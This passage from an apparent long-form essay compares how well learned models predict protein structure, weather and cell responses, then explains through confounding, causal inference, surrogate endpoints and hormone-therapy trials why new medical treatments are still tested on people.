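The network keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. The network repeatedly uses each table to update the other. It also compares pairs in triangles, because if position 12 is close to 57 and 57 is close to 80, then 12 and 80 cannot be far apart. The last part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and turns them until they form a three-dimensional shape. The program feeds this result back into the network several times.

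DeepMind tested AlphaFold in 2020 at CASP, a contest described in *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes other groups are still determining, so nobody can fit a model to the answers. AlphaFold's median error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Jumper and colleagues then tested AlphaFold on 3,144 chains published after the training data ended, leaving out those with a close relative in the data. The median error for these whole chains was 1.46 ångströms.

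AlphaFold's success depended on decades of experiments to determine protein structures, as Rothman (2023) points out in *Starting at Go*. DeepMind trained the network on those structures, had it predict the shapes of about 350,000 more sequences, and trained it again with the most confident predictions added. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimental structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58%.

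Many of the remaining amino acids belong to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, so they have no single correct structure to predict. Other proteins switch between shapes as they work, and AlphaFold usually gives only one of them. Its accuracy also falls sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. Many disease-causing mutations make a protein unstable, but AlphaFold often predicts almost the same shape for the mutant as for the healthy protein. Later systems can predict how proteins bind to one another, DNA and small molecules. Movement and instability remain harder to predict, partly because most structures in the database show a protein in only one position.

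### Weather

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of fluid flow to calculate how each box changes over the next few minutes. A learned model replaces those equations with a network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state several hours later. The model then uses that prediction as its next starting point, so 20 steps of six hours give a five-day forecast. TechSpot reports that DeepMind's system takes minutes on ordinary graphics chips, while physics-based forecasts need a supercomputer.

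Most developers train these networks on ERA5, a record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The Centre made it by combining decades of measurements from weather stations, balloons and satellites with a physics-based model that fills the gaps between them. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns some of its physics from that model. Forty years of the record, sampled every six hours, provide about 58,000 examples, each covering the globe. DeepMind also trained its hurricane model on the paths and wind speeds of nearly 5,000 past cyclones.

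DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic hurricanes better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at nearly every range in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model was ahead again in 2026, by as much as 30% at five days, in results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that normally takes about a decade.

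The Center's forecasters use such models, but their predicted paths would have been more accurate on average if they had copied those of DeepMind's model. They deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency, because officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predictions jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, judged that the official forecast settled on the right path sooner.

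The model predicted the strength of storms only as well as the official forecasts did. The best guidance on strength in 2026 came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases. In 2025, the European Centre's own learned model predicted paths well, but its predictions of strength were worse than assuming an average storm. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut this error to a third when tested on the 2025 season.

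Training a network to minimise its average squared error leads it to underestimate strong storms. If a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 100 or 200 kilometres an hour, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 150, which will certainly be wrong. DeepMind's model avoids this by producing many forecasts, some with a weak storm and some with a strong one. ERA5 also contributes to the underestimation because its grid is too coarse to show the full strength of the winds near a hurricane's centre.

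Learned models are least reliable for weather more extreme than anything in their training data. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones (category 3 to 5) from a model's training data. The model forecast ordinary weather as well as one trained on the full data, but it could not forecast category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some of that basin's strongest storms, because its training data included similar storms from other basins.

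Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in Dubai, where a storm in April 2024 brought twice as much rain as any storm in the region's training data. The learned model GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. They concluded that the model had drawn on similar storms elsewhere, and found no sign that it could extrapolate from weaker ones. So for a model trained on the whole globe, forecasting weather that is unprecedented in one region is often interpolation.

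Learned weather models can still do worse than physics-based ones on rare events. In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that the European Centre's physics-based model beat several learned models on heat, cold and wind that set records for their location, and that the learned models did worse the further a record exceeded the previous one. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) describes a similar weakness in Pangu-Weather, an early learned model that predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few typhoons that turned suddenly.

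Newer models have reduced the problem for cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. Two of the models, in versions set up for live forecasting, improved on the European Centre's physics-based forecasts by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. But most of those storms probably resembled others in the training data, so the test provides little evidence of how well the models would forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

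### Cells

A "virtual cell" is a computer model meant to predict how a cell will respond to an intervention, such as a drug or a change to one of its genes. Nearly every human cell contains the same genes, about 20,000 of which code for proteins, but cells use them to different degrees. When a gene is active, the cell makes RNA copies of it, which researchers can count. In the usual test, researchers make one gene more or less active, and the model has to predict how the RNA counts of all the other genes will change.

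*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models with methods simple enough to write on one line. Five were foundation models, which are large networks trained first on broad data, here from millions of cells, and then adapted to particular tasks. The data for the comparison came from an experiment in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of the remaining 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random divisions of the data.

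The main rival was an additive formula:

predicted activity = (activity after changing gene A) + (activity after changing gene B) − (activity in unaltered cells)

The activities are logarithms, so if gene A alone doubles the RNA count of another gene and gene B alone triples it, the formula predicts a sixfold increase. It uses no data on gene pairs. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the formula.

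The additive formula does well because genes mostly act independently. Of 124,000 combinations of a changed gene pair and an affected gene, only 5,035 (about 4%) showed an effect clearly different from the sum of the separate effects. Biologists are particularly interested in these exceptions, which the formula cannot find because it always predicts the sum. But the deep models were no better at finding them than a baseline that assumes changing the two genes has no effect. They rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and those predictions were usually wrong.

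In another test the models had to predict the effect of reducing the activity of a gene that was absent from their training experiments. None consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average effect of all the other genes. The best method was a linear model that used the effects of changing the same genes in a different type of cell. Training the foundation models on huge collections of mostly unaltered cells helped very little. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the models' developers to check their code, so misuse of the models probably doesn't explain the results. But the researchers used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

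Other groups found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from the drug company Pfizer, reports that a simple method beat the leading deep models. *Systema* reports that plain averages matched established models across ten datasets. An average is hard to beat because many interventions share side effects, such as slowing the cell's growth. But it can't help a biologist choose which gene to target, because it gives the same answer for every gene. Some later studies therefore used other measures of performance, and foundation models did better on some of them. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

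The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set up the Virtual Cell Challenge as a counterpart to CASP. In 2025 more than 300 teams submitted final predictions of how embryonic stem cells would respond when researchers reduced the activity of particular genes. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat simple baselines, although they had become better at telling apart the effects of different genes. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics. Participants also found that a model could raise its score for telling these effects apart just by exaggerating all its predictions.

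The 2026 contest used more measures and a harder task. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams received data on unaltered cells from six cell lines and had to predict the effects of interventions without data on any interventions in those cells. According to a Chinese technology report, DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a team from Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.44. Two independent researchers, competing as FlowState, came second with 0.33, using only public data.

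Other researchers had already measured the effects of changing 277 of the 300 test genes in leukaemia cells, and the leading teams whose methods are known started from such measurements and adjusted them for the new cells. Illumina (2026) attributes its result to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. The third-placed team had a foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, but it also combined the model's output with effects measured in other cells.

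Arc's analysis found that the leading models adjusted too little for cell type and predicted nearly the same response in every type. It also found that they predicted far too many affected genes.

| | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of one gene's effects in different cell lines | 0.55 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Genes that change significantly after one intervention | 22 to 44 | about 500 (winning team), 122 to 136 (third-placed team) |

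David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models still added little to what a biologist could already learn from a measurement in another cell line.

Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (1 December 2026). They trained a language model on 564 million cells and had it predict only how each response differs from the average one. They compared models across 32 tests, each of which held back certain drugs, genes, cell types or patients. CellGemma captured 49% of the signal that any model could capture given the experimental noise, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

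### Why the results differ

Protein structure suited models trained on data unusually well because a given sequence usually has one main shape, so two laboratories that measure it decades apart should get the same result. The physics of the atmosphere also stays the same over decades. But the effect of switching off a gene depends on the cell's type and state and on how long the researcher waits before measuring, so a prediction that is correct for one experiment may be wrong for another.

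The data on proteins and weather are also more consistent than the data on cells. Structural biologists have deposited their results in one public database since 1971, and the European Centre processed decades of weather measurements with a single program. FlowState had to reconcile 222 datasets from 128 studies, which used different methods and sometimes different names for the same genes. Repeats of a cell experiment often agree only modestly. Cell experiments also cover a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The leukaemia experiment tested 124 of the about 200 million possible pairs of 20,000 genes, in one type of cell.

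Finally, most test cases in protein structure and weather resemble the training data. Evolution reuses the same structural elements in many proteins, and most days' weather has close precedents somewhere. In cell biology, however, people most want predictions where they have the least data. The Arc Institute chose unfamiliar cells for its 2026 contest because many important cell types, including rare ones and those that will not grow outside the body, are difficult or impossible to experiment on. A model that works only for well-studied cells would replace few of the experiments that are still needed.

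Virtual cells also have to predict the results of interventions, whereas a weather forecast only has to predict what the atmosphere will do if left alone. This helps explain why collections of unaltered cells were of so little use. Some interventions, such as changing one DNA letter, are easier to predict. One genome contains many thousands of different control sequences, so even unaltered cells provide varied examples of how sequence affects gene activity. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues) describes a model that takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts how active its genes will be in a given type of cell. The model can then predict what changing one letter would do. It found twice as many of the variants that alter gene activity as earlier models did, with 90% of its selections correct.

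### Is a prediction without understanding a discovery?

Anyone with a copy of AlphaFold can inspect every number in the network, but nobody can use them to explain why a protein has its shape. Philosophers call such a program opaque. Large simulations are opaque too, though their programmers know which laws they put into them. Jumper and colleagues extracted the shape AlphaFold had reached at each stage of its calculation. For one protein, the right shape appeared early. For another, the predicted shape changed several times and settled only near the end. These intermediate shapes show when the network reached its answer but don't explain why it reached that one. AlphaFold also predicts only the final shape, not how a real chain folds into it.

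Krenn and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine a machine whose predictions are always right. They think it would have an enormous effect on science but would not satisfy scientists, who also want to understand. They take their account of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. In this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations.

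For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as many moving molecules can see at once that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Whether a theory meets this standard depends on who is using it, since a theory that is intelligible to an expert may not be to a student. By this standard, AlphaFold has not given biologists an understanding of protein shapes, because they still have to run the program to learn what it predicts for a new sequence.

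Krenn and colleagues apply the same test to machines. An AI would have scientific understanding if it could recognise the consequences of a theory without exact calculation, use them in a new context, and pass its understanding on to a human expert. They suggest that a referee question both the AI and a student it has taught, and compare their explanations with those of a human teacher and student. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) objects that an AI might help people understand something without understanding it itself. This seems right, since a telescope helps astronomers understand planets without having any understanding of its own, and AlphaFold's structures may likewise help biologists work out how a protein does its job.

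Other philosophers give understanding a much smaller role. Carl Hempel, who developed an influential account of scientific explanation, regarded it as a psychological by-product of science. J. D. Trout argues that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth, because people are overconfident and find explanations obvious in hindsight. Many astronomers presumably felt that they understood Mercury's orbit when they attributed it to Vulcan. On this view, a feeling of insight adds nothing to the evidence for a theory whose predictions have passed hard tests. De Regt can reply that intelligibility is a skill and not a feeling, and that others can test it by asking a scientist what would happen in a new case.

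Scientists have made discoveries without understanding them. Babylonian astronomers found that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, about 18 years, and used the cycle to predict them. Surviving tablets contain no physical explanation of why it works. A protein shape that AlphaFold predicts and a laboratory confirms is a discovery in the same sense, because someone has established a new fact, though not its explanation.

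Understanding also helps prediction, because it can show where a method will fail. An astronomer who knows that eclipses depend on the positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth can work out why the Babylonian cycle slowly drifts and when a series of eclipses will end. Supporters of pure prediction can answer that a program may learn from data where it is unreliable. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each amino acid, and these scores matched its real accuracy fairly well on 10,795 recent protein chains. But a confidence score learned from past cases can also fail on new kinds of cases.

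CellGemma's developers used it to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognise and attack. In laboratory tests, some of the selected compounds increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells. The developers could find these compounds without knowing why CellGemma had picked them. But the effects varied between cell lines, and without an explanation for that variation, researchers will have to test each new kind of tumour to find out whether the compounds work.

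## Why are medical treatments still tested on people?

Regulators ask for experiments on people, usually randomised trials, before they approve most new drugs. The health records of the hundreds of millions of people who take medicines usually can't replace these experiments, mainly because doctors and patients choose who receives a treatment, and whatever guides the choice often affects the outcome too. Biologists also know too little about the body to calculate most outcomes from its mechanisms, and plausible reasoning about mechanisms has led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed patients.

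### Confounding and randomisation

Suppose 2,000 people have a disease, half of them mildly and half severely. Doctors give a drug to 800 of the mild patients but only 200 of the severe ones, perhaps because very ill people tolerate it badly. The drug has no effect, so within a year 10% of the mild patients and 40% of the severe ones die in both the treated and untreated groups.

| | Mild patients (deaths) | Severe patients (deaths) | Death rate |
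|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, doctors choose | 800 (80) | 200 (80) | 16% |
| Untreated, doctors choose | 200 (20) | 800 (320) | 34% |
| Each group, chance decides | 500 (50) | 500 (200) | 25% |

The useless drug appears to cut deaths by more than half when doctors choose who gets it. Statisticians call this confounding. The confounder here is severity, which affects both who gets the drug and who dies. If doctors had instead saved the drug for the sickest patients, it would have appeared to increase deaths. Records on two million patients would not help, because they would only estimate the same death rates, 16% and 34%, more precisely.

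When patients are assigned to treatments at random, the groups differ only by chance. If half the patients are severe cases, each group of 1,000 will usually have between about 480 and 520 of them, which changes a group's death rate by less than one percentage point. Larger groups reduce the imbalance further. Randomisation also balances factors that nobody has measured or thought of, which no analysis of records can guarantee.

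### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this difference a notation. P(death | drug) is the probability of death among people seen to take the drug, which is 16% in the example. P(death | do(drug)) is the probability of death if somebody intervened and gave it to everyone, which is 25%. Pearl arranges questions on three levels: seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he gives the example of a shop owner who wants to know what would happen if a price were doubled. The owner cannot work this out from past sales data alone, because customers may react differently to the new price.

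Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe an imaginary drug that looks helpful in the records but is harmful on average. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. They all survive if they take the drug, and 70% survive without it. The other patients all die if they take the drug, and 30% survive without it. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure and none of the others do, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly for high blood pressure. For 10,000 patients, this gives:

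| | Take the drug | Survive | Do not take it | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150 | 2,150 | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant | 750 | 0 | 6,750 | 2,025 |
| All | 2,900 | 2,150 (74%) | 7,100 | 2,270 (32%) |

If a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% of patients would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. When doctors decide who gets it, 44.2% survive (4,420 of the 10,000). A trial that reported only the average effect would therefore persuade doctors to abandon a drug they were using well. If it also reported results by blood pressure, they would see that the drug raises survival from 70% to 100% in patients with high blood pressure.

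Bareinboim and colleagues prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which implies that for any system of causes, another system could produce exactly the same records yet respond differently to an intervention. For example, suppose half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or there may be a quarter of patients who would recover only if they took it, but whose doctors never prescribe it to them. In the second case, giving the drug to everyone would raise recovery to 75%. Researchers couldn't tell the two cases apart by collecting more records or using a faster computer.

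Trials have a similar limit, in that they generally cannot show on their own what would have happened to a particular patient, which is a question on Pearl's third level. If half the patients recover in both arms of a perfect trial, the drug may affect nobody, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have recovered.

The theorem applies to an investigator who has only the data. Someone who knows the laws of the system, as physicists do for a pendulum, can calculate the effect of an intervention directly, but medical researchers usually know only parts of the mechanism.

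The same limit affects learned models. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables in which a short, fixed rule is enough to predict observations, while predicting the effects of interventions requires information that grows as n². A model can therefore predict observations perfectly without having learned to predict the effects of interventions. These systems are worst cases, and a language model that has read trial reports has learned from more than observations. The problem is more direct for a model trained only on hospital records, which reflect doctors' decisions as well as patients' bodies. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, such records do not determine how the patient's underlying condition affects the outcome.

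### When records are enough

Records can reveal the effect of a treatment if investigators add the right assumptions. The simplest is that they have measured every confounder. If severity is the only one in the first example, they can work out the death rate at each level of severity and then weight those rates by how common each level is among all patients:

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.25

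The same sum for no drug also gives 0.25, so the apparent benefit disappears. The method requires some treated and some untreated patients at each level of severity. It also fails if investigators adjust for the wrong variables. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, for example, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment would hide the benefit.

Investigators cannot confirm from the records that they have measured every confounder, so they have to argue that they have, using what they know about how doctors prescribe and how the disease develops. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three mathematical frameworks for such problems, makes the general point that conclusions about interventions always require more assumptions than conclusions about associations.

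Sometimes people are divided into comparable groups by accident, much as they would be by a coin toss. In 1854 John Snow compared London households supplied by two water companies whose pipes ran along the same streets. One company had recently moved its intake up the Thames, above the city's sewage. Its customers suffered 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses, compared with 315 among the other company's customers. Both companies supplied rich and poor households, and most had not chosen their supplier with cholera in mind, so confounding was unlikely to explain the difference.

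Mendelian randomisation is a natural experiment that uses genes. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene at random, so a child's genes do not depend on the child's later diet, income or doctor. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues studied people born with variants of the gene PCSK9 that lower LDL cholesterol. White Americans with one such variant had 15% less LDL cholesterol and 47% less coronary heart disease than those without it. Drug companies were soon developing drugs that block the protein this gene encodes. In a large trial published in 2017, one of these drugs lowered LDL cholesterol by 59% but reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by only 15% over about two years. The genetic evidence was a good guide to whether the drug would help but a poor guide to how much, probably because the variants act for a lifetime.

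Genetic evidence can also suggest that a treatment won't work. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and companies spent heavily on drugs to raise it. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a genetic variant that raises HDL. If HDL itself protected the heart, carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks, but their risk was about the same as non-carriers'. Several HDL-raising drugs failed in trials, before or after the study.

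The method assumes that the variant affects the disease only through the substance in question. Many genes have several effects, so this assumption is often uncertain. People with different ancestry may also differ in both their genes and their way of life. For many treatments, such as surgery, no gene has a similar effect.

### CAST and surrogate endpoints

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting them to prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did this.

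According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them, a drug reduced the extra heartbeats as much as doctors wanted, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to receive a drug or a placebo.

The investigators soon stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to the final count in Journal Watch (1991), after an average of ten months 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* describes the result as especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia.

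A doctor could hardly have noticed the harm from experience. Among 20 such patients, one or two would die on the drugs and perhaps one without them, and heart disease would seem to explain every death. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, cites an estimate that drugs of this type killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. That figure comes from applying trial results to everyone who took the drugs, so it is very uncertain.

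The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Researchers use surrogates because they change sooner or more often than the real outcome, so trials can be smaller and shorter. Some are reliable, and Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives the example of blood pressure. Lowering it does not make people feel better, but trials had amply shown that doing so prevents strokes and heart attacks, so a company with a new blood pressure drug did not have to show this again.

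A surrogate can predict an outcome well in untreated people but stop predicting it when a drug changes the surrogate. Suppose 8% of heart patients with many extra beats die within a year, compared with 3% of those with few. If the beats cause the difference, suppressing them should reduce deaths from 8% to 3%. If a scar in the heart muscle causes both the beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats will leave the death rate at 8%. If the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm in 5% of patients, the rate will rise to about 13%. Records of untreated patients would look the same in all three cases.

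In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates. Roughly, once researchers know a patient's value on the surrogate, knowing whether the patient received the treatment should not help them predict the outcome any better. The extra beats fail this test. Patients with fewer of them normally have a lower risk of death, but encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats and still raised the death rate, so the drugs must have also affected survival in a way the beats did not reflect. But *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that passing the test does not prove that a treatment works through the surrogate. Even a randomised trial assigns only the treatment at random, so other factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome can still confound the link between them.

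Other surrogates have failed in the same way. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* mentions fluoride, which made bones denser but increased fractures. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a sepsis drug that brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours but raised the death rate. The guidelines in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* therefore recommend that researchers state the evidence supporting a surrogate for the particular treatment, disease and population they are studying. This is sensible because a new drug may have side effects that earlier drugs did not.

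### Hormone therapy

For hormone therapy after menopause, doctors had evidence from patients as well as a plausible mechanism. Oestrogen improves the balance of fats in the blood and widens blood vessels, so it seemed likely to protect the heart. Observational studies supported this. Howick describes one from 1987 that compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, and found lower death rates among those taking it from all causes except cancer.

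The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to take either oestrogen plus another hormone or a placebo. In the 2002 results, the hormone group had about seven more coronary events, eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers per 10,000 women per year than the placebo group. It also had fewer hip fractures, and the overall death rate was about the same in both groups.

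According to Howick, women in the earlier studies who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones can hardly protect women from murder, so this was a warning sign that the groups differed in other ways, such as wealth or where they lived. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as smoking, but not for every difference between the groups.

Besides confounding, many observational studies had a problem with timing, because they compared women who were already taking hormones with women who were not. If the risk is highest soon after starting, as it seemed to be in the trial, some of the women harmed would have stopped treatment or died before follow-up began. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed a large observational study of nurses as if it were a trial, following women from the time they started treatment, and much of the disagreement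 with the trial disappeared. Better analysis can therefore correct some observational evidence, though in this case the researchers already knew the trial's result.

Most women in the trial were over 60, but women usually start hormones around menopause. Some researchers think hormones protect the heart only in younger women, an idea known as the timing hypothesis. *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reports a long-term study that found no increase in heart attacks, strokes, blood clots or deaths among women aged 45 to 59. This supports using hormones at that age, but it doesn't show the protection doctors once expected.

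Official advice has changed as well. The US Food and Drug Administration put its most severe type of warning on hormone products in 2003, as Dopico (2026) recounts in *The HRT Boomerang*, and announced in November 2025 that it would remove most of it. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that the new labels still mention heart disease and breast cancer, but less prominently. According to CBS News' *New guidelines back use of hormone therapy for menopause, perimenopause symptoms* (2026), a leading organisation of American obstetricians and gynaecologists now recommends hormones for many women with symptoms such as hot flushes. These changes do not overturn the trial's finding on whether older women should take this combination to prevent disease.

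### Do doctors need to know the mechanism?

Cases like these strengthened evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s and ranks kinds of evidence by how much doctors should trust them. Randomised trials, and reviews that combine them, are at or near the top. One ranking from Oxford puts reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom, and a teaching version from New York puts animal and test-tube research below expert opinion. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, quoted in *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, defends this distrust by arguing that countless treatments have made scientific sense, and some even worked in animals, but did nothing for patients. Most drugs tested in human trials never reach the market.

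According to Howick, reasoning from mechanisms often fails for two reasons. First, scientists rarely know all the mechanisms that a drug will set off. A standard chart of human metabolism, only one of the systems a swallowed drug encounters, has 49 explanatory notes, including several that mark unknown steps. Second, it is hard to predict how a mechanism will respond to an intervention. One survey listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Sildenafil (Viagra) was first tested as a treatment for high blood pressure, but it did little for that and turned out to cause erections.

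Howick would accept mechanistic reasoning as evidence if scientists knew every important link between treatment and benefit, including how each behaves under intervention, and allowed for the complexity of these links and the role of chance. His example is a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Good studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a wider windpipe makes breathing easier. He thinks this was enough evidence for the treatment. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and in 2008 they reported that patients did breathe better.

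The goitre argument works because the uncertain biological steps had already been tested in people and the remaining step was simple mechanics. Before CAST, doctors knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats but only assumed that this would prevent deaths. Howick's conditions would have excluded the argument for those drugs, but they would also exclude most arguments for new drugs, since scientists seldom know every important step before a trial.

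Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, give mechanisms a larger role. They argue that to establish that a treatment causes an effect, scientists normally need to show both that the two are correlated, after allowing for confounders, and that some mechanism connects them, though they need not know its details. Their historical examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in the 1840s that doctors could prevent deadly infections in maternity wards by washing their hands in a chlorine solution. Most of his colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they did not yet have germ theory to explain it.

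Howick draws the opposite lesson, that waiting for a mechanism led to the deaths of many mothers. He adds that doctors used aspirin for about a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics work.

Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, replies that trials can themselves provide evidence of a mechanism. If the results of enough good trials agree, and researchers have ruled out bias, chance and other explanations, something must connect the treatment to the effect, even if nobody knows what. Howick finds this circular. If a trial is enough to show that a mechanism exists, requiring a mechanism adds nothing to requiring a good trial. That objection seems right for cases like aspirin, but the thesis still matters when other evidence makes a mechanism unlikely.

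Both philosophers discuss a tongue-in-cheek trial from 2001. Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients hospitalized with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. In 2000, years after the patients had recovered or died, someone said a prayer for one group. That group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and the differences were statistically significant.

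Williamson thinks the result shows that other evidence can outweigh a well-designed trial, since no mechanism accepted in science can change the past. Howick thinks readers can reject the study based on its own results and methods, because the intervention did not reduce deaths, the differences were tiny, and anyone who measures enough outcomes will find one that differs by chance.

Suppose, generously, that such a prayer has a one in a million chance of working, and that luck would produce a result this good one time in a hundred. The trial then raises the probability that the prayer works to only about one in ten thousand, by the same Bayesian formula that Dawid applied to string theory. A critic of the trial's methods can also conclude that the prayer probably didn't work, but the low starting probability comes from what people know about mechanisms. Williamson is right that this knowledge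 counts, though it doesn't follow that doctors need evidence of a mechanism for every treatment.

Mechanisms matter most when nobody can run a trial, for example because it would be unethical to give people a suspected poison. Williamson describes two decisions by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. In 2002 the agency had only limited evidence from human studies that aristolochic acid, which occurs in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. A decade later the human evidence was still limited, but the evidence for a mechanism had become strong, and the agency classified the acid as a cause of cancer. The other decision was about mobile phones. Two large studies found that the heaviest users had more of certain cancers, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak. The agency thought chance or bias was a more likely explanation and did not conclude that phones cause cancer.

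Knowledge of mechanisms also helps researchers decide what to test. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* attributes the poor results of existing drugs against the disease partly to weak mechanistic evidence and partly to testing too many hypotheses. These problems make each other worse. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 10 work, in trials that detect 80% of effective drugs and wrongly pass 5% of useless ones. They will get 8 correct positive results and about 50 false ones. If better reasoning led them to choose 1,000 drugs of which 200 work, they would get 160 correct positives and 40 false ones.

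Doctors may also use mechanisms to judge whether a trial's result applies to patients unlike the participants. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, warn that this is less reliable than many people think. For example, the timing hypothesis that oestrogen protects healthy arteries but not diseased ones is plausible, but so was the earlier idea that it protected everyone's. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026) continues the argument for weighing evidence from both mechanisms and trials, and the dispute remains open.

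### Treatments that needed no trial

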